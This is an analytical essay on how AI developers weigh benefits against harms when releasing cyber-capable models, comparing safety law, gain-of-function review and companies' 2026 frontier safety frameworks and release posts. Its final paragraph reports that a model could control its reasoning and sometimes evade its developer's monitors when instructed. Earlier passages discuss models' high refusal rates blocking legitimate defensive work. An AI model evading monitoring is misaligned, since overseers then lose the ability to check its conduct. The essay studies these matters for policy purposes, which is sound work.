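An AI developer could follow part of this procedure by testing benefits with a control group and publishing the evidence separately from the judgment about whether the benefits justify the harm. The developer could also limit access to the users who gain most, but obtaining consent like the patients' would be much harder.

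### The British rule on reducing risk

British safety law limits how much an organization must do to reduce a risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a tunnel wall collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted a duty to do what was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said the employer could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

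As Koessler and colleagues explain, the modern framework originated in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and industries in several countries have since adopted it. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the risk and compare it with an upper limit. If the risk is above the limit, the activity may not go ahead, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk.
2. Compare the risk with a lower limit, below which it is broadly acceptable.
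3. If the risk lies between the limits, identify further safety measures and compare the cost of each with the harm it would prevent.
4. Adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

The British nuclear industry must not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and a risk below 1 in a million is considered broadly acceptable.

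The British rule is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A guard rail that costs £3 million and prevents injuries worth £1 million would fail an ordinary analysis. Under the rule, the employer would probably still have to install it. The law sets no fixed ratio, but a cost three times the benefit is not clearly a gross disproportion.

In the worked example, defender-only access can be treated as a safety measure. Compared with general release, it prevents 160 in harm but gives up 300 in benefits, about 1.9 times as much. Subtracting harm from benefit favors general release, while the British rule would probably favor defender-only access. The comparison is inexact because the rule traditionally counts the employer's own costs, not the benefits customers miss. Still, it shows that a developer can meet the condition B > H₂ − H₀ and fail a well-established test of reasonable safety.

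Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the rule vague and think it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A developer who had to keep paying for ever smaller improvements might also delay a useful product for a long time. But the rule gives developers a continuing reason to look for safer options, which they lack if they may release any model whose benefits outweigh its harms.

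### The gain-of-function review

Research on dangerous viruses is the closest precedent for release decisions. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Supporters expected such experiments on viruses to help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared a modified virus would escape from a laboratory. In October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air.

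The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In May 2015, the board set out how to assess the risks and benefits, and a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, then did the analysis. The NSABB Working Group's draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), called the analysis thorough and generally well done, but concluded that it could not support a direct comparison of risk and benefit for any proposed project.

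Gryphon could estimate the risk of laboratory accidents only in relative terms. It compared an accident involving a modified virus with the same accident involving an unmodified one, so the result depended on the strain chosen for comparison. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon used the 1918 pandemic strain, which is already so dangerous that no modification seemed to add much risk. The NSABB Working Group noted that comparison with a milder strain could have made the same experiments look more dangerous.

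The benefits were even harder to assess. Gryphon did not quantify them or estimate how likely each one was to materialize, but it did ask whether other kinds of research could deliver the same benefits. The clearest unique benefit came from experiments that help seasonal flu vaccine strains grow faster, and the reviewers did not consider enhancing the growth of weakened vaccine strains a significant risk. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon found few unique benefits. Some work on bird flu might help with surveillance, but only after other advances.

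The reviewers concluded that the potential benefits of some studies do not justify their risks, and that deciding which ones involves value judgments. The working group proposed eight principles for funding decisions rather than a list of forbidden experiments, according to the NSABB (2016) summary of its meeting that May. One principle requires that the potential benefits to society justify the risks, and another that no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same scientific question at less risk. A project has to satisfy both, so a large benefit is not enough if a safer method would produce it. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a similar case-by-case review.

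A developer could apply the principle about alternatives even without a reliable estimate of total benefit. In the worked example, the developer would have to explain which part of the 300 requires general release and why giving more users vetted access could not provide it.

### Who may accept harm on others' behalf

The comparison with medicine fails most clearly on consent. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a risk in return for a chance of better health. A hospital that criminals attack using a released model has usually not agreed to the risk, and it may receive none of the benefits. Antibiotics are probably the closest medical parallel, because treating one patient can encourage resistant bacteria that later infect other people.

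The other two fields partly address this problem. British safety regulators tolerate a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers but only 1 in 10,000 for the public, who have not chosen the risk and do not receive wages for it. In gain-of-function research, people outside the laboratory do not consent either, but a public funding agency weighs the risk on their behalf. In most AI releases, the company that decides to release the model also profits from it.

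Consent seems to make a large difference to what people will tolerate. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with estimates of benefit and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Later researchers questioned his method, partly because people often take risks without knowing about them or having a real alternative. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but a developer still should not justify a risk to the public by pointing out that people accept greater risks when they drive or ski.

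The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This is less strict than requiring everyone's consent, which would rule out cars, power stations and most other useful technologies. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. By Hansson's standard, a developer would have to show that the people whom a release endangers also gain from the wider practice of releasing models. If a release endangered small hospitals, the developer could help to meet the standard by giving free patches and backups to those hospitals rather than only to banks.

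*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats consent as a matter of combining many people's views. It proposes, among other conditions, that society should not consent to an option if only a few people support it or if a clearly better option exists. Applied to AI releases, the second condition has much the same effect as the gain-of-function principle about alternatives. The paper does not specify how much support is needed, so that must be decided for each application.

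#### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives, because much of the harm from a release falls on people outside the company. Commey expresses the incentive problem as a formula. Leaving out discounting, a developer's payoff from a policy is:

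U = π − χJ

Suppose that releasing a model adds 100 to the developer's profit and 160 to total harm, and brings no other benefit. Society loses 60, but a developer who bears 10 percent of the harm still gains 84. The release remains profitable until the developer's share of the harm reaches 62.5 percent. Making developers pay for more of the damage would therefore improve their decisions, although no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

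Later work mostly agrees that democratic processes should decide how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept, and says regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. It recommends that, until regulators act, developers state their tolerance openly and consult the public. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr for a stricter division of labor, in which technologists measure the risk and democratic deliberation determines what is acceptable.

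Public decisions have their own weaknesses. Regulators can be slow, and they may blame themselves more for harm they allowed than for benefits they prevented. Voters in one country cannot consent for victims in another, and cyberattacks cross borders easily. These problems are reasons to consult more widely, but they do not give a developer the authority to decide alone.

### The objection that only the sum matters

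The strongest objection to separating risk reduction from offset is that only total harm and total benefit matter. A death that a cancer drug prevents matters as much as a death that a failed hospital server causes. If a release prevents more deaths than it causes, a rule that blocks it because the benefit counts as offset rather than risk reduction makes the world worse. The people who would have received the drug have not consented to go without it, either. Whether a benefit counts as risk reduction can also depend on how broadly someone describes the harm, which seems a poor basis for decisions about people's lives.

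The objection is strong. In the worked example, a rule that limits total harm to 900 would block a general release that is better than defender-only access by 140. A careful supporter of the single sum can accept part of each of the four main replies.

#### Thresholds

A fixed limit on harm can produce better results than weighing harm against benefit for each release, because whoever does the weighing often has an interest in the answer. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to conclude afterward that a risk was acceptable. A limit set in advance makes this harder, though it also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. A developer that weighs harm against benefit can still underestimate the harm, and it can also overestimate the benefit.

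Supporters of the single sum can accept limits for this reason, but they cannot raise a limit whenever a particular release looks attractive, because the limit would then restrain no one. Koessler and colleagues, however, recommend using risk thresholds as only one consideration among several while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable.

#### Distribution

If gains and losses are simply added up, a $1 million gain spread across many customers cancels a $1 million loss to a small hospital. Economists sometimes defend this by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the hospital receives nothing unless someone pays it, and money cannot fully make up for a death.

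The calculation can give more weight to losses to people who are poor, vulnerable or already worse off. In the worked example, the benefits of 300 exceed the added harm of 160 unless each unit of harm counts at least about 1.9 times as much as a unit of benefit. A critic who thinks losses to unprotected hospitals deserve twice the weight of gains to software customers would reject the release. No measurement shows what the weight should be, and applying one requires separate figures for the benefit and harm to each group.

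#### Irreversibility and very large losses

Some regulators give large accidents more weight than their expected damage would suggest. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to 1 in 100,000, divided by N².

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability allowed | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
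| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A simple sum would allow the same number of expected deaths in every row, but the Dutch rule allows ten times fewer with each step. Someone who supports the single sum might explain this difference by saying that a disaster also overwhelms hospitals and disrupts society, so its full damage grows faster than the number of deaths. That may be true, but the estimate would then have to include the extra damage.

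Irreversible decisions need a different correction, which is to compare acting now with waiting. Suppose that publishing a model's weights has an 80 percent chance of a net gain of 100 and a 20 percent chance of a net loss of 300. The expected result is a gain of 20. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect but would reduce the result by 10, whether or not the developer then publishes. The developer could publish only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing immediately has a positive expected result. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting would only reduce the expected gain from 20 to 10.

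A complete comparison of benefits and harms includes the value of keeping the choice open. Most arguments for release omit this value because they compare releasing a model with never releasing it, and leave out the option of releasing it later. This value matters most for downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall them.

#### Unequal certainty

Adding estimates of benefit and harm together can hide that one is much weaker than the other. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. They list other methods, including robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one best estimate. They add that these methods remain largely untested on advanced AI.

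We can run a small version of such a test on the worked example. Suppose the benefits could be anywhere from 50 to 550 and the added harm from 80 to 320.

| | Added harm of 80 | Added harm of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of 50 | Net loss of 30 | Net loss of 270 |
| Benefits of 550 | Net gain of 470 | Net gain of 230 |

At these extremes, whether the release is worthwhile depends on the benefits, not the harm, which a single estimate of 300 − 160 = 140 would not have shown. The developer should therefore spend the next month measuring the benefits, for instance by counting the software people use rather than the code models write.

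An analyst can answer most of these replies with a single sum that uses suitable weights, includes a value for waiting and treats uncertainty honestly. The sum cannot determine who has the authority to choose the weights, and calculating it still requires separate estimates of harm and benefit.

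## What developers' release rules allow each claim to decide

AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. A claim that a model's benefits offset its harm can change the decision under a weighing rule, which compares harm with benefits, but not under a threshold rule, which only limits harm. A claim that the model reduces risk can change the decision under either kind of rule.

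In the earlier example, a general release with 30 percent coverage raised yearly damage from $1,000 million to $1,148 million. The table applies three invented rules to that release, first with other benefits worth $100 million and then with one change at a time. In the last row, a rival has already released a similar model, so yearly damage would be $1,100 million without the release and is still $1,148 million with it.

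| Situation | Total harm may not exceed 1,100 | Increase may not exceed 100 | Benefits must exceed the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Fails (1,148) | Fails (148) | Fails (100 against 148) |
| Benefits rise to 300 | Fails (1,148) | Fails (148) | Passes (300 against 148) |
| Coverage rises to 50 percent | Passes (980) | Passes (−20) | Passes (100 against −20) |
| A rival's model raises the baseline to 1,100 | Fails (1,148) | Passes (48) | Passes (100 against 48) |

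Better defense is the only change that allows the release under all three rules. Larger benefits help only under the weighing rule. The rival's model helps under both rules that measure harm relative to the baseline, although people suffer as much damage as before.

### The published rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is mainly a weighing rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026) are threshold rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses thresholds, with an exception for publishing weights. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

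None of these documents gives a number for the highest acceptable expected harm. The companies mostly define capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This leaves more room for argument than the invented rules do.

| Document | Can hardening outside the model count? | Can benefits count? | Can rivals' models count? |
|---|---|---|---|
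| Google | Yes, in setting how well to protect the weights; not mentioned for other safeguards | Yes, when publishing weights | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI promises to support it but does not state that it counts | Not among the listed grounds | Yes, under conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the acceptance test |
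| Meta | Meta promises to study it but does not state its effect | Yes, in choosing among adequate safeguards | For comparison only |
| Anthropic | Not addressed directly | Yes | Yes, with extra approval |

The rules also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's governance document sets a lower threshold, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A release that led to many small ransomware attacks could stay below both thresholds. Passing such a test therefore does not show that cyberattacks as a whole will do less damage.

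### Where benefits can change the verdict

Benefits have the largest role in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For each threat, the company assesses the risk that remains after its own mitigations. It then explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Because these are separate steps, a reader can accept the risk assessment but reject the judgment about benefits.

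Anthropic used a threshold rule until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below set levels or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) describes the version that replaced it as a comprehensive rewrite. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing mitigations.

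Anthropic does not have to weigh benefits against risks when it releases a model. It does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require a new judgment about benefits then. Someone assessing a release may therefore find an updated account of the risks but an old account of the benefits.

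Google allows an offset in a narrower place. For a model that reaches one of its critical levels for misuse, Google sets two conditions for accepting the residual risk of an external release:

1. Safeguards such as refusals and monitoring have brought the risk of harm to an acceptable level.
2. The weights have adequate protection against theft and tampering, or Google judges that the "benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

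The second condition needs some exception for open models, since a company cannot publish weights and also keep them from being stolen. But the exception puts an offset claim inside a finding about residual risk. If Google used it, the company could call the residual risk acceptable even though nothing had made harm less likely or less severe, and a reader would have to ask which ground Google had relied on.

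The first condition still applies to an open release, because publishing weights is a form of external deployment. So on a strict reading, benefits alone cannot justify publishing a dangerous model. But Google also warns that people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, which makes the first condition hard to meet. Google does not say how the two conditions fit together, which benefits count, who must receive them or how to measure them.

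The exception has no upper limit on capability, so it covers even a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google recommends its strictest security for such a model because unrestricted access could be catastrophic. A rule can thus require strong protection for weights and still allow a developer to remove that protection after judging the benefits favorably.

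OpenAI leaves benefits out of the corresponding test. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group considers the model's capabilities, how harm could occur, how effective the safeguards are, and the risk other companies' models already pose. An offset claim does not fit any of these grounds.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, however. Leaders can reject the group's recommendation, and their role includes accepting residual risk. The framework does not list the reasons they may use, so benefits could influence their decision without appearing in the safety assessment. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

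OpenAI sets a firmer limit in its governance document, where it says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently minimize the risk. Its assessment considers the scale and probability of harm and the adequacy of safeguards, with a safety margin for uncertainty, but does not mention benefits. The document is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, companies are to set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and proceed only if a model meets them, so the limit depends largely on the criteria each company writes.

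Meta considers a model's benefits when choosing safeguards, but those benefits can't justify exceeding its risk limit. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower", meaning that the model could no longer make such a contribution. Meta also promises to look for safeguards that preserve the benefits of its models. For example, if two filters both reduced the risk enough, Meta could choose the one that blocked fewer legitimate researchers. If neither filter reduced the risk enough, the value of the research would not make the model acceptable under the rule.

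Meta's previous framework ruled out releasing high-risk models and required the company to stop developing critical-risk ones. The 2026 version allows it to proceed in both cases if mitigations work well enough. Evidence that safeguards reduce risk therefore carries more weight, but an offset claim cannot replace it.

### Where outside defense can count

Stronger defenses can affect a release decision before anyone estimates residual risk, because several companies test models against defended systems. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity includes models that can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One of Meta's example criteria for high risk is that a model breaks into a realistic corporate network within ten attempts without triggering an alert from standard defenses. If ordinary defenses improved, the same model might fail at these attacks and need fewer safeguards.

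This way of crediting defense is sound because it depends on protection that organizations already have, but it works only if the test systems resemble the real ones. A company that tests its model on a well-run corporate network may learn little about a small hospital with outdated software. The credit does not depend on who paid for the defenses or whether the released model helped to build them.

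Google counts expected defense when deciding how well to protect a model's weights. For models that give strong help with cyberattacks, it argues that automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that stricter security, which would hinder innovation, is probably not warranted. This argument uses both claims, because it treats defense as lowering the expected harm and counts the innovation preserved as a benefit. Google cites only the "potential" for automated defense and does not require evidence that fixes will reach exposed systems.

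By contrast, Google says that defenses against some biological and chemical threats are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage. Yet it recommends the same level of security for these threats as for cyber. In the biological case, it also reasons that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Comparing the two levels therefore does not show how much credit Google gives to cyber defense.

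The rules are less clear about whether hardening can lower the residual risk of a release. Google lists factors its assessment could include, such as the effectiveness of safeguards and the number of people who will have access. The list does not mention outside defenses, but it is open-ended, so a developer could argue that widespread patching makes a successful attack less likely.

OpenAI's safeguard guidelines for models that reach the High level include a promise to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefense. To show that its safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI can argue, for each known route to severe harm, that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Limiting access to defenders fits the third argument, but hardening systems, for example by patching a hospital server, fits none of them. OpenAI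 does not present these arguments as the only possible approach.

Meta comes closest to asking the question directly. When a model reaches Meta's threshold for cyber capabilities, the company promises to study how much the model helps attackers and defenders, given their actual skills, funding and motivation. It will also consider giving defenders special access. But Meta does not specify how the results would affect its decisions. Even if defenders gained more than attackers, the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and the rule would still require safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

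Some acceptance criteria do not take outside defenses into account. For biological risks, for example, Meta requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 percent of the time under common attacks on its safeguards. Better air filters or larger vaccine stocks would not change these scores, so they could affect the decision only if Meta changed the criteria.

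Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after "our mitigations", which suggests measures that the company itself takes. These include measures outside the model, such as its plan to give policymakers recommendations on early detection of and response to novel biological and chemical weapons. Risk Reports also cover any other considerations material to the analysis, so the company could include patches or outbreak monitoring by others. The policy does not specify how much evidence this would require.

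Anthropic's policy also has no capability threshold for cybersecurity. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic can still discuss catastrophic cyberattacks in a Risk Report, where it would weigh a claim about cyber defense in a general comparison of risks and benefits instead of testing it against a threshold for cyber misuse. Whether the claim is labeled risk reduction or benefit would then matter less to the decision, though Anthropic would still have to avoid counting a prevented break-in as both.

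### Rivals' models as a change of baseline

Several companies allow themselves to consider what other developers have already released. This changes the baseline for judging a model's risk, but it is neither risk reduction nor a benefit, because total harm does not fall and nobody gains anything.

Google applies this reasoning to both of its conditions. A similar public model with weaker safeguards can support a finding that Google's model adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker protection for its weights if it at least matches what others give to comparable models. Google defines its critical levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may compare the residual risk with that of models people can already use. A model can therefore be dangerous by the first comparison and still be acceptable by the second.

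OpenAI sets stricter conditions for lowering its requirements. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. However, OpenAI also lists risk from other companies' models among the ordinary grounds for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, without attaching these conditions.

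If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, its policy requires it to describe its competitors' models and safeguards and explain how they affected its decision. It must also report its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

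Meta compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones to anticipate risks and choose tests. Its rules have no clause that lowers the required safeguards because a rival's are weak, but the baseline could still affect its results. Meta describes several cyber threats by comparison with what people could do without frontier AI, yet it defines an experiment on added capability as one in which the control group can use existing AI models. As those models improve, the experiment will tend to show a smaller effect from each new model.

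#### The case for counting rivals

If attackers already have an equivalent model, withholding another one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm. A rule that ignored this could also weaken the more careful companies. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Google similarly considers security of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts it.

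Considering competitors can also support stronger commitments. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay development and deployment as needed. Anthropic is more willing to make this commitment because a delay would not simply let a less careful company take the lead. GovAI adds that Anthropic has promised to match competitors' mitigations when these are more effective and cost about the same.

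#### The objection that each developer can cite the others

Suppose three companies offer similar models, which together add 400 units of damage a year. If any one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and yearly damage would fall by only 10 units. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its model adds 10. The three reports would account for 30 of the 400 units, and nobody would take responsibility for the other 370.

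Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis, for example, refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company acting alone may be unable to avoid those risks, but the three companies could avoid them together. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. This disclosure lets readers see the total risk but does not reduce it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats such candor as the main aim of the reports.

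The details of a clause affect how far safeguards can fall. Suppose that the three models block 95, 90 and 60 percent of attempts at misuse. If companies may match the weakest safeguards, all three can end up at 60 percent. If they must stay more protective than the weakest company, as OpenAI requires of itself, the first two can fall to 61 percent and the third cannot use the clause. That difference is small, and OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, does more to prevent a decline. A popular model that went from blocking 95 percent of attempts to 61 percent could increase overall risk because it could reach many people who had never used the weaker rival.

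That condition is also the hardest to verify. Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk stays the same when one company relaxes its safeguards to match another. A developer would need evidence that the relevant attackers already use the rival's model or could easily switch to it. The rival's score on a capability test would not establish this.

The baseline can also move back. If the rival strengthened its safeguards or withdrew its model a month later, the release would add much more harm than the developer had estimated. In its governance document, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which could include a change in a rival's safeguards. A developer could respond to such a change by restoring its own safeguards if it hosted the model, but not if it had published the weights.

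## How actual release arguments move between the claims

Companies usually explain a release in a blog post that mixes statements about safeguards, defense and benefits. Labeling each statement as safeguard, risk reduction, offset or change of baseline shows which ones the decision depends on. A change of baseline concerns what attackers could do even without the release. Statements that only describe the model or admit a risk need no label.

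Four decisions from 2026 are enough for a comparison. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. OpenAI expanded its program for defenders in August, made GPT-6 Astra generally available in September and gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in November.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it gave several reasons for limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations. The table shortens them.

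| Anthropic's reason | Label |
|---|---|
| The model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people | None; it describes the danger |
| Similar skills will soon spread, including to people who may misuse them | Change of baseline |
| Selected organizations should use the model now to find and fix flaws in important software | Risk reduction |
| Wider access to such models requires safeguards that block their most dangerous outputs | Safeguard |
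| Wider access would eventually help customers with security and much else | Offset, for later releases |

These reasons fit the decision. The defensive claim supports limited access, which is all Anthropic granted, and the wider benefits are a reason to release similar models later, once the safeguards exist.

The contribution of the partners' access is harder to estimate. Anthropic's own staff scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, and they could have done that without giving it to anyone else. Compared with internal use alone, the partners' access added only the fixes that Anthropic could not have brought about itself, such as those in private code.

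### The expansion of Daybreak, August

Daybreak is OpenAI's program for giving security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. On August 10, OpenAI split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. The table lists the reasons in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

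| OpenAI's statement, shortened | Label |
|---|---|
| Attackers will increasingly use AI, at "unprecedented speed and scale" | Change of baseline |
| Trusted defenders should have advanced AI before attackers use it at scale | Risk reduction |
| The usual filters can also block legitimate defensive work | Offset as written |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0 percent of advanced security requests | Offset as written |
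| Google fixed a serious flaw that the model found in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Risk reduction |
| Models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment" | None; it admits a risk |
| "Despite these risks", access for defenders is "crucial to accelerating and automating cyber defense" | Offset as written |
| OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and limits what users may do | Safeguard |

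The argument centers on the sentence that begins "Despite these risks." In it, OpenAI admits that the release creates risk and then gives a reason for accepting that risk, which is how an offset claim works. The sentence also passes the replacement test for an offset, because "Despite these risks, we believe that access for cancer researchers is crucial to accelerating cancer research" would give just as good a reason.

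OpenAI's sentence refers only to the speed and automation of defensive work, though a sympathetic reader could take this defensive benefit as a promise of less harm. To turn the sentence into a risk-reduction claim, OpenAI would have to add that faster defense will prevent break-ins. For the strong version, it would also have to add that faster defense will prevent more damage than the reduced safeguards cause. OpenAI may well believe both.

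OpenAI also appeals to fairness when it describes this access as "democratizing". Someone might think it unfair for only large companies to have the best security tools, even if wider access prevented no attacks. Fairness is a legitimate reason for wider access, but it counts as a benefit rather than a reduction in risk.

The test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and benefits are not among the listed grounds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, below its Critical level, and described the access controls. Its post explains why OpenAI wanted to accept the risk, but does not state how much risk OpenAI thought remained or that the controls sufficiently minimize it. OpenAI promised to publish a system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, at a later date.

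### What "requests completed" measures

The main figure in the Daybreak post comes from an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
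| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses almost all of these requests. Nearly all the increase came from training a model to refuse less. But OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, so most of them will not get the 95.0 percent rate, though they may rarely need to make such requests.

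The measure addresses a real complaint. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A security tester who has permission to attack a client's network cannot do the job with a model that refuses to help.

But completing a request is not the same as preventing an attack, or even repairing a flaw. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber helps, while the other models refuse. A tester could use the tool to check a company's laptops, but a thief could also use it to take over accounts. The completion rate would be the same for both, so if someone stole a Daybreak Red account, the 95.0 percent rate would measure how helpful the model was to an attacker.

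OpenAI's other tests show that models that refuse less do not always do better defensive work. When OpenAI asked models to find flaws in a program and report them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on a difficult exploit-writing test in the standard setting.

To connect the completion rate to harm, an analyst would need to know what share of the additional answers lead to fixes. For every 1,000 requests like those in the test, GPT-5.6-Cyber would answer 935 more than GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters. Defenders would gain about 19 fixes if 2 percent of those answers led to a fix nobody would otherwise have made, and about one if 0.1 percent did. OpenAI could estimate the share by following a sample of Daybreak customers for a few months.

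The November launch of GPT-6 Cyber came with a more informative version of the measure. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that the model completed 100 percent of requests for general safety work and patching, 96 percent of requests to build exploits and 97 percent of requests for authorized attack exercises. The separate figure for patching is useful because patching is the category closest to hardening.

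Another comparison from the same launch mixes willingness with ability. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in a test of attacks on remote systems, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. Astra's score of zero doesn't show whether it could have done the tasks.

### The general release of GPT-6 Astra, September

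OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing Astra mainly in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, two days before the release. The company had concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

| OpenAI's statement, shortened | Label |
|---|---|
| The safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Safeguard |
| Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguard |
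| A small group of testers gets the advanced cyber functions first, and Daybreak Blue follows | Safeguard |
| Helping defenders find and fix flaws "remains a central pillar of our safety approach" | Risk reduction |
| Extra safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work | None; it admits a cost |
| OpenAI wants the benefits of AI to be broadly accessible | Offset |

OpenAI's conclusion that it could release Astra depends on the safeguards. The stated case would be no weaker without the sentences about defenders and broad benefits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, focuses even more on safeguards. Its seven points cover misuse, alignment, monitoring and similar matters, and none uses defensive benefits to justify the release.

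One of the seven points even counts against the release. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Astra as better at consequential cyber work and better aligned overall, but harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

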